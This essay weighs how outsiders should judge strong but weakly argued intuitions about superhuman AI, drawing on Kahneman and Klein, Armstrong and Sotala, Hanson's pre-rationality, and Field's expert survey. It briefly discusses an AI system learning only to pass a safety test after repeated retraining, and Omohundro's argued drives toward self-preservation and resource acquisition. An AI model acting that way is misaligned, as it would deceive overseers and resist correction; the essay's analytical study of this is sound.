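Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated and experienced specialists were no better at it than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that large historical developments are too complex to forecast. They point out that the twentieth century would have gone very differently if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female, but nobody can know how. Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that there has been a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise of this kind emerges only under specifiable conditions.

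A subject can be too irregular for anyone to learn, or regular but new to the person judging it. Kahneman and Klein's example of the second case is a fire in a skyscraper whose supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The fire obeys ordinary physics, but the firefighters have never seen one like it, so their instincts may fail them. An engineer with a good theory of how steel behaves could still help.

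Researchers can sometimes identify the cues that a skilled person uses but can't name. Nurses in one intensive care unit could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The researchers then confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital. Such interviews are a useful check on someone with good judgement and poor arguments, but Goertzel and Muehlhauser had no incidents involving superhuman AI for an interviewer to ask about.

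### Applying the conditions to AI

People who work with AI get plenty of practice at guessing what the next model will be able to do, because developers release new models every few months and publish test results with them. But individual participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did no better than a rule that extended current trends. Research on other experts has found much the same. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared people's judgements with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the people did better in eight, and there was no difference in the other 65. Rules have an advantage when cues are weak because they use those cues consistently. A bystander can give some weight to an experienced person's feeling about the next model, but should check whether that person usually beats a projection of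 past scores.

It is harder to predict how a trained system will behave in situations unlike those in its training. Researchers can put a system in a new situation and see what it does, so someone who does this often may acquire some skill at predicting the results. But what they learn from today's systems may not hold for much more capable ones.

The feedback can also mislead them. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by retraining a system every time it fails a safety test. The system will probably pass eventually and so seem safe, even if it has only learned to behave well on that test.

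Nobody has had practice predicting what a system far beyond humans would want, because no such system exists. Kahneman and Klein write that without opportunities to learn, an intuition can be valid only by "a lucky accident". This counts equally against Muehlhauser's intuition and Goertzel's.

The record of similar intuitions doesn't count against arguments for either view. Astronomers can calculate the path of a comet that nobody has seen before because they have a well-tested theory of gravity. A theory of how minds acquire goals might make similar predictions possible for superhuman AI, but neither side had one in 2012.

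A defender of the institute could reply that it predicts only a broad outcome, which is much easier than predicting details. Anyone can say that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. This is a reasonable point, but people are confident about the grandmaster because they know how thousands of such games have ended.

Skill at one task often fails to carry over to a closely related one. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. Financial analysts may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but unable to tell whether its shares are cheap. Such people can easily become overconfident, because they know a lot about their subject and are often right about the near future, while the feedback on their long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous.

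An AI researcher who correctly predicted the last five models has earned confidence in predicting models, which is a different question from what a superintelligence would want. The tournament's results fit this, since accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk.

A person's confidence is little help in judging their intuition, because it often depends on how well the information fits together rather than how good it is. Kahneman and Klein warn that flimsy, repetitive evidence makes people too sure. This is a particular danger for people who have spent years discussing the same few AI scenarios with one another. Declining to answer some questions is a better sign. The weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists Klein studied typically resisted requests to judge matters outside their competence.

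### What happened to earlier predictions about AI

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, so a bystander can also look at how those predictions turned out. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a collection of 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year.

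The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. About 36% of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. A cynical explanation is that this is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant, but too far away for anyone to prove the prediction wrong during the researcher's career.

The paper also claimed that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but this was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that listed the method behind each prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had that label, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and four other people appeared in both groups, and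 Goertzel was not among the experts. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction.

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* includes a new analysis by Armstrong that divides the predictors by occupation.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
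| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups do seem to differ in when they expected AI. People who work on artificial general intelligence, as Goertzel does, expected it soonest. We can't tell from this whether their predictions were more or less accurate.

The 2012 paper also compared 15 failed predictions with the rest and found that both groups put human-level AI at similar distances into the future. The correction doesn't affect this comparison, which didn't use the misread column. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because until human-level AI exists, every prediction whose date has passed is a failure, however good people are at forecasting. A correct prediction made in 1990 of human-level AI in 2040 couldn't be counted as a success until 2040. The favourite range of 15 to 25 years ahead also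 hasn't run out for recent predictors, since counted from 2012 it covers 2027 to 2037. The record therefore shows that many people expected AI too early, but gives little evidence about the later dates.

Dates are also only a small part of the dispute between Goertzel and the institute. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the mistaken claim about experts, which nobody had yet corrected. But most of the paper examines five well-known predictions, several of them about what AI would be like.

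In 1955 four researchers proposed a summer conference at Dartmouth College. They thought that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The four included Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who designed IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer. They knew as much about AI as anyone at the time, but the problems turned out to be far harder than they expected.

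Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy. He noticed that early successes in AI led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. He also saw that the ambiguity of human language would be a serious obstacle. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Dreyfus was more reliable than the Dartmouth group, even though by all reasonable measures the group should have been more reliable than him.

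Kahneman and Klein's conditions partly explain this. The Dartmouth group had experience turning difficult problems into formal models, and computers could already do mathematics that only very skilled people had been able to do. Understanding ordinary English was a different kind of task, and they had never had feedback on it, though it looked no harder to them.

Bystanders should not assume that outsiders are reliable. Armstrong and colleagues say that outsiders' predictions are usually wrong, and Dreyfus took his own too far. He wrote that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and thought that in the long run people would need something other than digital computers. By 2014 digital computers could beat every human at chess. They now also cope well with ambiguous language, so his record looks worse today than when Armstrong and colleagues praised it.

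The prediction closest to the dispute is Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that AI systems of almost any design would develop drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues thought he had provided strong evidence that this could happen, but that he needed further assumptions to show that it very probably would. For instance, many intelligent people don't seek power or try to improve themselves, so he had to assume either that machines would be different or that these people would change if they became superintelligent. Goertzel had noticed that the institute's case had the same gap between what might happen and what almost certainly would.

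Armstrong and colleagues also reported that critics had suggested many easy ways to remove the danger from advanced AI, and that the people warning about it had found a flaw in each. They concluded that any new rebuttal is probably wrong too, especially if it seems obvious. This is useful to a bystander because it is a track record for a type of argument rather than for a person. However, the critics' opponents were the ones judging the rebuttals, and Sotala, a co-author, had worked for the institute. A long series of failed rebuttals also supports the claim that AI could be dangerous more than the claim that it will be.

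### Is the fear of superintelligence a religion?

Some critics group the intuition by its content with past beliefs about the end of the world. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski did this in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence*, available on his site Idle Words. He began with arguments about intelligence itself, for example that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier. He then made what he called the outside argument, part of which is that belief in superintelligence is a form of religion. He said believers imagine building something with the powers of God, feel they have to act immediately, and need money. He also counted four ways they expect superintelligence to make them immortal.

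In a passage that (Roughly) Daily reprints, Cegłowski imagines visitors who make an ironclad case that a UFO is coming. Someone who judges only the case will believe them, but someone taking the outside view will notice their robes, beads and remote compound and conclude that they belong to a cult. The comparison still circulates ten years later, for example in Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

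The Singularity Institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. The reply accepts that most people who expected the world to change radically in the near future have been wrong. But it argues that the same reasoning would have dismissed some people who were right, and that an objection that works equally well against true and false claims can't help anyone tell them apart. Many people had wrongly believed they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. If the crop scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, people could have rejected the prediction because almost nobody in history could credibly claim the same.

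This is a good reason not to treat the outside view as final, but the outside view is still useful. If one extraordinary claim in a thousand is true, a bystander who doubts them all will be right about the other 999. MIRI points out that the one mistake could be fatal when learning by experiment is too dangerous. That may justify precautions against an unlikely danger without making the danger likely.

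MIRI also argues that "argument screens off evidence from authority". If someone who looks like a crank sends you a mathematical proof, their appearance is useful evidence until you have checked every line, after which it no longer matters. MIRI says that people who have heard good arguments about AI likewise don't need to put much weight on whether the speaker looked like a crank at first.

Few people can check every line of an argument about superintelligence. Suppose a listener finds 90% of sound arguments convincing, but also 10% of unsound ones. Being convinced then makes the conclusion's odds nine times higher. A starting probability of 10% rises to 50%. If the listener started at one in a thousand because the claim resembled a cult's, the probability rises only to about 0.9%. So the choice of reference class still matters after the listener has heard the argument.

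Screening off also applies only to the confidence that the argument supports. If Goertzel was right that the institute's feeling was much stronger than the claim it could defend, the rest of its confidence came from intuition, and a bystander can fairly use outside evidence to judge that intuition. The same is true of Goertzel's confidence in OpenCog.

The religious comparison also has problems. One version, sometimes called the "Rapture of the Nerds", is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions, found that only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, and concluded that the evidence didn't support it. Several of Cegłowski's other complaints, such as that believers become megalomaniacs, are about effects the belief could have on people even if it were true. MIRI similarly observes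 that nobody would decide how much to spend on nuclear security based on whether the physicist Leó Szilárd's temperament impressed them.

The record also has a selection problem, like the one with AI dates. Nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every extinction prediction that people can look back on has failed. This doesn't explain all the failures in the class, because people would have been around to record a correct prediction of a UFO landing.

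MIRI adds that the belief looks respectable even on the surface, and names prominent AI researchers such as Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. Someone judging by appearances could therefore just as easily classify the fear as a warning from leading scientists about their own field.

### Choosing the class

Hanson uses a different reference class. He treats AI, or software copies of human brains, as the next in a short series of great transitions that includes the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry. He uses the pattern of earlier transitions to predict when the next will come and how fast it will be. Farming and industry transformed whole economies, which fits his view that no single AI project will leap far ahead of the others.

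Yudkowsky objected that people choose reference classes to suit the conclusion they favour. Hanson's list is flexible enough that MIRI cited a version of it against Cegłowski, as evidence that pivotal times occur and that ours could be one.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a pattern like Hanson's by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still be there. The ancient Greeks could have started an industrial revolution, or Europe could have had much less coal. If the dates of the transitions could easily have been different, the pattern in them may be an accident. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip, does better on this test, because it is hard to imagine technological civilization continuing without something similar happening.

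In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to do so because organizations adapt slowly to new technology. The comparison helps predict how quickly businesses will adopt AI, but it is less useful for predicting what a superhuman AI would want, because electricity has no goals. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to remain in control of AI, which is a large part of what the institute disputes.

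The choice of class can therefore reproduce the original disagreement.

| Class | What usually happens | Whose view this favours |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the world is about to be transformed | They fail | Cegłowski's |
| Great economic transitions | Growth speeds up across whole economies | Hanson's |
| Electricity and the internet | Large changes take decades | Narayanan and Kapoor's |
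| Contests between humans and less intelligent animals | The humans win | The institute's |
| Children whose parents raise them with care | They turn out reasonably well | Goertzel's |

People can accept the same class of cases and still disagree about what it shows. Cegłowski's example of a contest between humans and animals is Australia's campaign against emus in the 1930s, which the emus won. MIRI's example is the long fight against rats, in which people went from clubs and cats to traps, poison and birth control.

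A bystander can choose a class more fairly by naming and defending it before looking up its record. Someone who would have abandoned the class if the record had come out the other way isn't really persuaded by the record. The class should also include some successes, or at least allow for them, so that someone using it could in principle have identified a Borlaug.

The cases in a reference class should share something that affects the outcome. The Wright brothers resembled earlier people who thought they could fly, but their success depended on whether their machine could generate enough lift. The religious comparison is therefore poor evidence about superintelligence, because a belief's emotional appeal has no effect on what a machine will do. It is better evidence about the believers, since it suggests why they might hold the belief even if it were false.

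It also helps to judge a prediction separately from its author. For predictions by non-experts, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber had made them, and checking that this doesn't change how convincing they seem. If several classes pass all these tests and still lead to very different answers, a bystander should stay uncertain rather than pick a favourite.

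Even a careful bystander can face the same circular problem as Sotala and his friend, who would have had to settle their question before they could tell whose field was the better guide to it. Suppose the bystander is choosing whether to compare AI with electricity or with how people treat less intelligent animals. Electricity is the better comparison if AI remains a tool, and the animals are better if AI pursues its own goals and becomes much more intelligent than people. To choose between them, the bystander would already have to know which of these will happen, which is what the comparison was supposed to help predict.

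Armstrong and colleagues say that when experts from different fields disagree, a bystander needs objective criteria for deciding which field is relevant, since there is no evidence that people are good at choosing between experts. They recommend looking for a good track record, clear predictions that could turn out false, close contact with empirical evidence and a willingness to depart from theory. But they admit that judging these qualities is subjective, and their example of Dartmouth and Dreyfus shows that a sensible choice of expert can turn out badly.

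Circular reasoning is easier to avoid on narrower questions. Muehlhauser and Goertzel could probably have agreed that past test scores are the right reference class for predicting the next score, but they had no shared basis for choosing a reference class for the goals of a superhuman machine.

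## Tracing what caused the intuition

People who can't agree on a reference class can still ask where each intuition came from. The main question is whether the person would have had the intuition even if it were false. If so, the fact that they have it is not evidence that it's true.

Failing this test doesn't make a belief unreasonable. Someone who posted a letter last week believes it has arrived, and would believe this even if it were lost. The belief is reasonable because nearly all letters arrive. But the sender is equally likely to hold it whether it is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and hearing it doesn't change the probability for a bystander who already knows how reliable the post is.

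A superhuman AI that doesn't exist yet can't have caused anyone's intuition about it, but the intuition could still be connected to the truth if the two share a cause. The motions of the Earth and Moon, for example, will cause next year's eclipse and also led astronomers to predict it. Similarly, an intuition about AI could come from something that will also affect how the machine behaves, such as the way learning systems acquire goals.

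### A novel and a start-up

In 2012, another commenter asked Dai whether he would worry about AI if the Singularity Institute and its community had never existed. Dai answered that his worry was older than the institute. In 1997 he had written that there was "a very realistic chance" that the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, would be undesirable to many people. He suggested that the only entity to emerge from it might have the personality of the Blight, a malevolent superintelligence in a novel by Vernor Vinge.

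The date makes it unlikely that Dai simply absorbed the worry from the institute's circle. The Blight suggests a different cause, Vinge's novels, which Dai said had strongly influenced him. He hoped that the same ideas in a dry academic paper would have affected him just as much, but he didn't know how to check. He also wasn't sure that being unmoved by the paper would have been more rational.

That last doubt matters because a vivid story can make an unlikely danger feel likely, but it can also get readers to take seriously a danger they would otherwise have dismissed for sounding strange. Even if Dai knew that the paper would not have moved him, he would still have to work out which of these the novels had done.

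A different participant included fiction in a list of biases that can distort beliefs about AI. They thought fiction was a poor guide because writers play on fear, so the market decides how many frightening futures people read about. They accepted that fiction can bias people either way, depending on what they choose to read, but argued that even a small bias matters when there is little real evidence to correct it. A hopeful novel won't much distort an engineer's estimate of a bridge's strength, because the engineer has calculations and test results, but someone estimating how a superintelligence will behave has much less evidence to rely on.

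Suppose 60% of thoughtful readers of Vinge would come to fear superintelligence whether or not it is dangerous. Their fear would then be no evidence of danger. If only 40% would fear it if it isn't dangerous, because some would notice a flaw in the idea, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a bystander who began with a 50% probability of danger should move to 60%. Nobody knows the real percentages, but they probably aren't very far apart for readers in the 1990s, who had almost nothing to check the novels against.

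Goertzel's confidence has a comparable cause. Looking back on his dot-com company, he wrote, "We really did have a better idea about how to make computers think." He was flattered that strangers had faith in his team, but thought their faith was largely justified. By his account, a great deal of time and money had gone into the AI, and even the businesspeople were getting excited. People who have invested that much in a project usually believe in it whether or not it will work.

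Building a system also teaches people about it, so at least one cause of Goertzel's intuition could have made it more accurate. What he learned is hard to separate from the effect of his investment, because both came from the same years of work. The institute had an investment too. Its staff had built careers on the danger, and its donors gave money because they believed the danger was real.

### Hanson's argument about priors

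Suppose two people have shared all their evidence and still disagree. They may say that they started from different priors (the probabilities they gave a claim before considering the evidence). Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that this explanation is incomplete, because each person also has beliefs about how people come to have their priors.

In the usual mathematical models of belief, everyone knows everyone's prior, so nobody can wonder why they have the prior they do. Hanson therefore adds an imaginary earlier stage at which a person doesn't yet know which priors people will receive. The person's beliefs at that stage, called their "pre-prior", cover ordinary facts about the world as well as the processes, such as genes and upbringing, that will determine people's priors.

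Hanson then requires the two to fit together:

qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

Here E is any event, such as "the universe is infinite", and n is the number of people. The priors they receive are p₁ to pₙ, and pᵢ(E) is the probability that person i's prior gives to E. The pre-prior of person i is qᵢ, and the vertical bar means "given that". The left side is the probability that person i would give to E, at the imaginary earlier stage, on learning who would receive which prior. Hanson calls the condition pre-rationality. It requires people to treat having received a certain prior as information, and to hold exactly the beliefs that this information would justify.

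His main example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose the first astronomer's prior gives an infinite universe a probability of 80% and the second's gives it 20%. The condition has to hold for every way the priors could have turned out, including the one in which the astronomers had each other's priors. So the first astronomer's pre-prior must give an infinite universe 80% given the actual priors and 20% given the swapped ones.

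So the first astronomer can't regard the swap as irrelevant to the size of the universe. If it were, the two probabilities would be equal, but one is 80% and the other is 20%. If he thinks the two arrangements were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule implies that he was four times as likely to receive the 80% prior in an infinite universe as in a finite one. In Hanson's phrase, he must believe that his prior would "track truth".

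He can't say the same of his colleague. The right-hand side of the equation contains only his own prior, so once he knows his own prior, hers gives him no further information about the universe. He must believe that her prior tracks the truth only so far as it varies with his. If she is pre-rational and keeps her own prior, she must believe the reverse. They therefore disagree about where their priors came from as well as about the universe, which is the "origin dispute" in Hanson's title.

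Hanson thinks that what scientists know about the origins of people's attitudes seldom supports the belief that one person's attitudes came from a more reliable source than another's. Suppose there is a gene for optimism, and one sibling inherits it while the other doesn't. Under Mendel's rules, both had the same chance of inheriting it, and that chance didn't depend on whether optimism is justified. Hanson sees a similar problem with culture. If children pick up their attitudes by copying adults, there is little reason to think that one child was much better than another at copying the true ones.

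Suppose two people disagree about whether a superhuman AI would be hostile. The pessimist puts the probability at 90% and the optimist at 10%. The pessimist came across a frightening novel at sixteen and the optimist came across a hopeful one, but it could just as easily have been the other way round. To justify moving from even odds to 90%, the pessimist must believe that he was nine times as likely to become the pessimist in a world where such an AI would be hostile as in a world where it wouldn't. He has no reason to believe that, because which novel he happened to find didn't depend on whether such an AI would be hostile. The optimist has the same problem with the 10%.

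The argument applies only to differences in priors, since Hanson counts anything a person has learned as information. Goertzel could therefore reply that he and Muehlhauser differed because he had spent years building AI systems. If Sotala is right that intuition comes from patterns the mind extracts from hundreds of forgotten cases, most of the difference would also come from information, but information that people can't easily share. Given Hanson's result, Goertzel and Muehlhauser still can't just say that people start from different places. Each has to name something he learned, or some other reason why his own intuition is the better guide.

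### Objections to pre-rationality

Dai tested the pre-rationality condition on a simple robot that has to predict whether a coin will land heads. Its programmer tosses a second coin to decide which prior to give it. One result makes the robot "optimistic", with a 60% probability of heads, and the other makes it "pessimistic", with 40%. Suppose the robot is optimistic and learns how its prior was chosen. It knows that the two coins are unconnected, so it would still give heads 60% if it supposed that it had received the pessimistic prior. But pre-rationality requires it to give heads only 40% in that case. The robot can satisfy the condition only by believing that the coins are connected, which it knows to be false.

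Hanson suggested that a robot in this position should change its prior to match its pre-prior. Dai replied that this wouldn't help, because the optimistic robot's pre-prior is also 60%. It would conclude that its own prior was fine and that the pessimistic one would have been a mistake. A pessimistic robot reasoning the same way would stay at 40%. The robots would therefore keep disagreeing even though both knew that a coin toss had caused their disagreement.

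Another commenter wondered whether the condition rules out sensible people. Suppose a lottery decides who gets to build an AI. A careful winner builds one that gives every lottery ticket the same small chance of winning, but a superstitious winner would have built one that expected its owner's tickets to win. The careful winner's AI can reasonably conclude that it would have had silly beliefs if the superstitious person had built it. Hanson agreed that anyone who thinks this way is not pre-rational as he defined the term. He wanted to show that people who all accept that none of them is crazy can't excuse a disagreement by citing different priors.

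This limit is serious in disputes about AI, because a participant who privately thinks the other side's intuitions come from a foolish process can keep disagreeing without feeling any pressure from Hanson's argument. Given that argument, though, a bystander is entitled to ask for evidence that the other side's process is worse.

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, shares Hanson's sense that something is wrong with Dai's robot, even though it breaks no law of probability. In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* he admits he has no idea how the correction should work. He imagines a robot whose memory is occasionally altered by cosmic rays. Its designers could program it to repair its beliefs when it finds signs of damage, which looks like a step towards pre-rationality. But Hanson doesn't explain what a mind must be like to repair its beliefs when it discovers that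 their origin was arbitrary.

Demski also worries that nobody has a pre-prior. It is what people would have believed before they had any beliefs, so it isn't obvious why it should constrain their beliefs now. He thinks it is reasonable for two people to average their beliefs if they differ only because of genetic chance, but not to average their values. However, beliefs and values can be hard to separate. Goertzel's remark about stupid goals, for example, was partly a value judgement and partly a prediction.

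Hanson answered the complaint about method by saying that a complete procedure for becoming rational is too much to ask for all at once. He saw himself as adding one constraint to a growing collection. That is a fair defence of the paper, but people who discover that their intuition has an arbitrary cause still don't know what to do about it.

Hanson does mention one possible standard, a prior based on the average attitudes of the human species, which may not violate the condition. Demski reads him as recommending that people move towards it. A commenter objected with an example in which everyone rolls a die at birth for each of many claims and gives the claim a probability of one tenth of the number rolled. The average is 35%, and the commenter saw no reason to prefer one meaningless number to another. Someone else replied, correctly, that the average at least removes the random variation.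 In the example, this lowers a typical person's expected Brier score by about 0.03 whether the claim is true or false. The gain is small because averaging does nothing about errors that everyone shares. If all humans tend to imagine other minds as more like their own than they are, the average human intuition about superhuman AI will have the same fault.

### Debunking arguments

Philosophers call it a debunking argument when someone claims that a belief loses support because its cause has no connection with its truth. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of thinking that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. That memory caused the belief and is also a good reason for it. Someone who says "You only fear AI because you read Vinge", however, means to name a cause that isn't a reason.

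White doubts that such a discovery undermines a belief by itself, partly because almost every belief depends on some accident. A doctor may have chosen medicine because of a television drama, but that doesn't make her diagnoses worse, because she has since learned how to make them. Dai may similarly have come to the subject through a novel and found better reasons later. He needs to know whether his intuition still rests on the novel, but that is hard to find out because he can't forget the book and see what he then believes.

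It also matters whether a cause was irrelevant or misleading. If a bathroom scale shows random numbers, its owner should ignore it and keep their earlier estimate of their weight. If it always reads two kilograms too high, the owner should subtract two kilograms and keep using it. So a misleading source can be more useful than an irrelevant one if people know the direction and size of its error. Someone who exaggerates every danger, but exaggerates large dangers more, is still worth listening to because they rank the dangers correctly.

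Fiction that sells by frightening people probably leads its audience to overestimate the danger of superhuman AI, and pride in their work probably leads AI builders to underestimate it. An outsider can lower the pessimist's estimate of the risk and raise the optimist's, but has no principled way to decide by how much, because nobody knows how large either error is.

Even a completely successful debunking argument doesn't show that the belief is false. Suppose a bystander starts by giving hostile AI a 30% chance, and thinks the pessimist is three times as likely to have their intuition if AI will be hostile as if it won't. Hearing about the intuition raises the bystander's probability to about 56%. If the bystander then learns that the intuition had nothing to do with the truth, the probability should return to 30%. It shouldn't fall below that, because an intuition unrelated to the truth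 isn't evidence against hostile AI either.

If the bystander also hears from an optimist whose intuition is equally strong evidence in the opposite direction, the two intuitions cancel out and the bystander ends up at 30%. Debunking both leaves the estimate at 30%, but debunking only the optimist raises it to 56%, and debunking only the pessimist lowers it to about 13%. Someone who investigates the causes of only one side's intuitions can therefore push the estimate in either direction by choosing which side to investigate.

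People are tempted to set aside another person's opinion by calling that person biased. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne 2015) discusses when this is reasonable. The 2012 exchange with Dai shows how hard it can be to judge. Dai said that none of the biases on the list that included fiction applied to him, except perhaps fiction. Another participant, who thought highly of Dai's intelligence, didn't find this credible, because everyone sees such biases in other people and misses their own. Dai then explained his reasons and invited others to point out biases he had overlooked, which is about as much as anyone can do alone.

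If the bystander started with more weight on one intuition than the other, debunking both will shift their view somewhat, because the side with more weight loses more. They are left with the probability they would have reached from arguments and outside evidence alone, which for superhuman AI could fall anywhere in a very wide range.

### Who becomes an expert

Asking a large group of specialists won't even out accidents of reading and upbringing if those accidents also affect who becomes a specialist. People who find the case for AI risk convincing when they first hear it are much more likely to spend years studying it than people who find it silly.

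Imagine that 1,000 students hear the case that superhuman AI is dangerous, and 100 find it convincing. Half of those 100 go on to specialize in AI risk, but only 1% of the other 900 do. The field then has 50 believers and 9 doubters, so about 85% of its specialists think the danger is real, although 90% of the students were not convinced. This can happen without anyone reasoning badly or learning anything more after hearing the case.

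The specialists' agreement also depends surprisingly little on whether the danger is real. Suppose the case would convince 150 students if the danger were real and 100 if it weren't. With the same career choices, 90% of the specialists would be believers if the danger were real and 85% if it weren't. A bystander would have trouble telling these apart and would learn more from the original students, of whom 15% would be convinced if the danger were real and 10% if it weren't. But the students know far less than the specialists, so a bystander who relies on them avoids the specialists' self-selection but loses their expertise.

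There is some evidence of this kind of selection. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts were much more likely than the superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup. Many of the experts may have been worried before they became experts, but this doesn't show that they were wrong to be more worried than the superforecasters.

Selection affects sceptics just as much. Someone who expects advanced AI to be useful and manageable has a good reason to join a company that builds it, and someone who expects it to kill everyone has a good reason to stay away. Some worried people join AI companies hoping to make them safer, but selection would still occur if most stayed away. It could therefore produce a consensus among engineers that people can control AI, just as it could produce a consensus among risk researchers that they can't. Someone who uses selection to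 dismiss one group has to discount the other as well.

People who changed sides are more informative, since the filter alone would have left them where they began. But a count of converts has to include those who left the field, because a risk researcher who decides the danger is imaginary may take a job elsewhere and be missing from later surveys of risk researchers.

### Field's survey

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of what AI experts know about safety research and what they believe about the risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 answered. About two thirds of the respondents were academics. Only ten or so were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

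Field found two clusters of beliefs among respondents. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The clusters resemble the two sides of many older disputes about AI, but Goertzel doesn't fit neatly into either, since he expected AGI to have a mind of its own and to be benevolent.

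The survey also asked about concepts from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent systems with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which is a misreading of his own result.)

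People who knew the concept better were less likely to think that an AI can always be turned off. The correlation was −0.30, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. This was the strongest of the fifteen reported correlations between familiarity with safety concepts and the main beliefs about risk, but it accounts for only 9% of the variation in the answers. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was almost uncorrelated (0.09) with agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. About 77% of all respondents agreed with that statement, including many who didn't know the terminology.

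Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. On this debunking explanation, sceptics hold their view because they haven't read the arguments. But familiarity and worry would also be correlated if people who were already worried had gone and read the research, or if a third factor, such as having friends in the field, led to both. Field also acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer the survey.

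A sceptic could conclude from his data, with about as much support, that people fear AI because they don't know how it works. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the technical side of machine learning. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a kind of statistical model, were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about, with a correlation of 0.28. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and holding that view was −0.14, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

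Field included an experiment that could have helped establish the direction of cause. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages and compared their views before and after. The passages were a sober summary by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, a warning about technology in general by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. This is close to the comparison Dai wished he could make between the novel and the dry paper.

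Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but none of the passages had a statistically significant effect. Field takes this as evidence that the two clusters are robust worldviews. The result could equally reflect the small sample, since only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage if evenly divided. Reading an excerpt for five minutes is also very different from reading a whole novel at an impressionable age or spending several years in a research field. To find out whether study makes people worried, researchers would need to record people's views before they begin studying, then track everyone who started, including those who lost interest and left.

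## Mapping how the intuition produced the arguments

Some of a person's arguments about superhuman AI may have led them to their intuition, while others came later, when someone asked for reasons. The commenter in *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?* who suggested drawing a graph for each party gave no instructions, but a bystander could go about it like this:

1. Write down each side's intuition in words that its holder accepts.
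2. List the arguments the holder gives for it.
3. Draw arrows to show what led to what. An arrow from the intuition to an argument means that the person looked for the argument because they already believed its conclusion.
4. Mark the arrows that also give logical support, where the first item is a good reason to believe the second.
5. Ask how confident the holder would be if one of the arguments turned out to be wrong, and then if all of them did.

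People may find an argument for reasons that have no bearing on whether its conclusion is true. A juror who dislikes a defendant's manner may search the alibi for a gap and find one. Although the dislike that prompted the search isn't evidence of guilt, the gap is, no matter who found it.

The last step has to include removing all the arguments at once, because someone with two good arguments, either of which would be enough on its own, will lose little confidence when only one fails. But if they are 90% sure with all their arguments and 85% sure without any, the arguments account for very little of their confidence.

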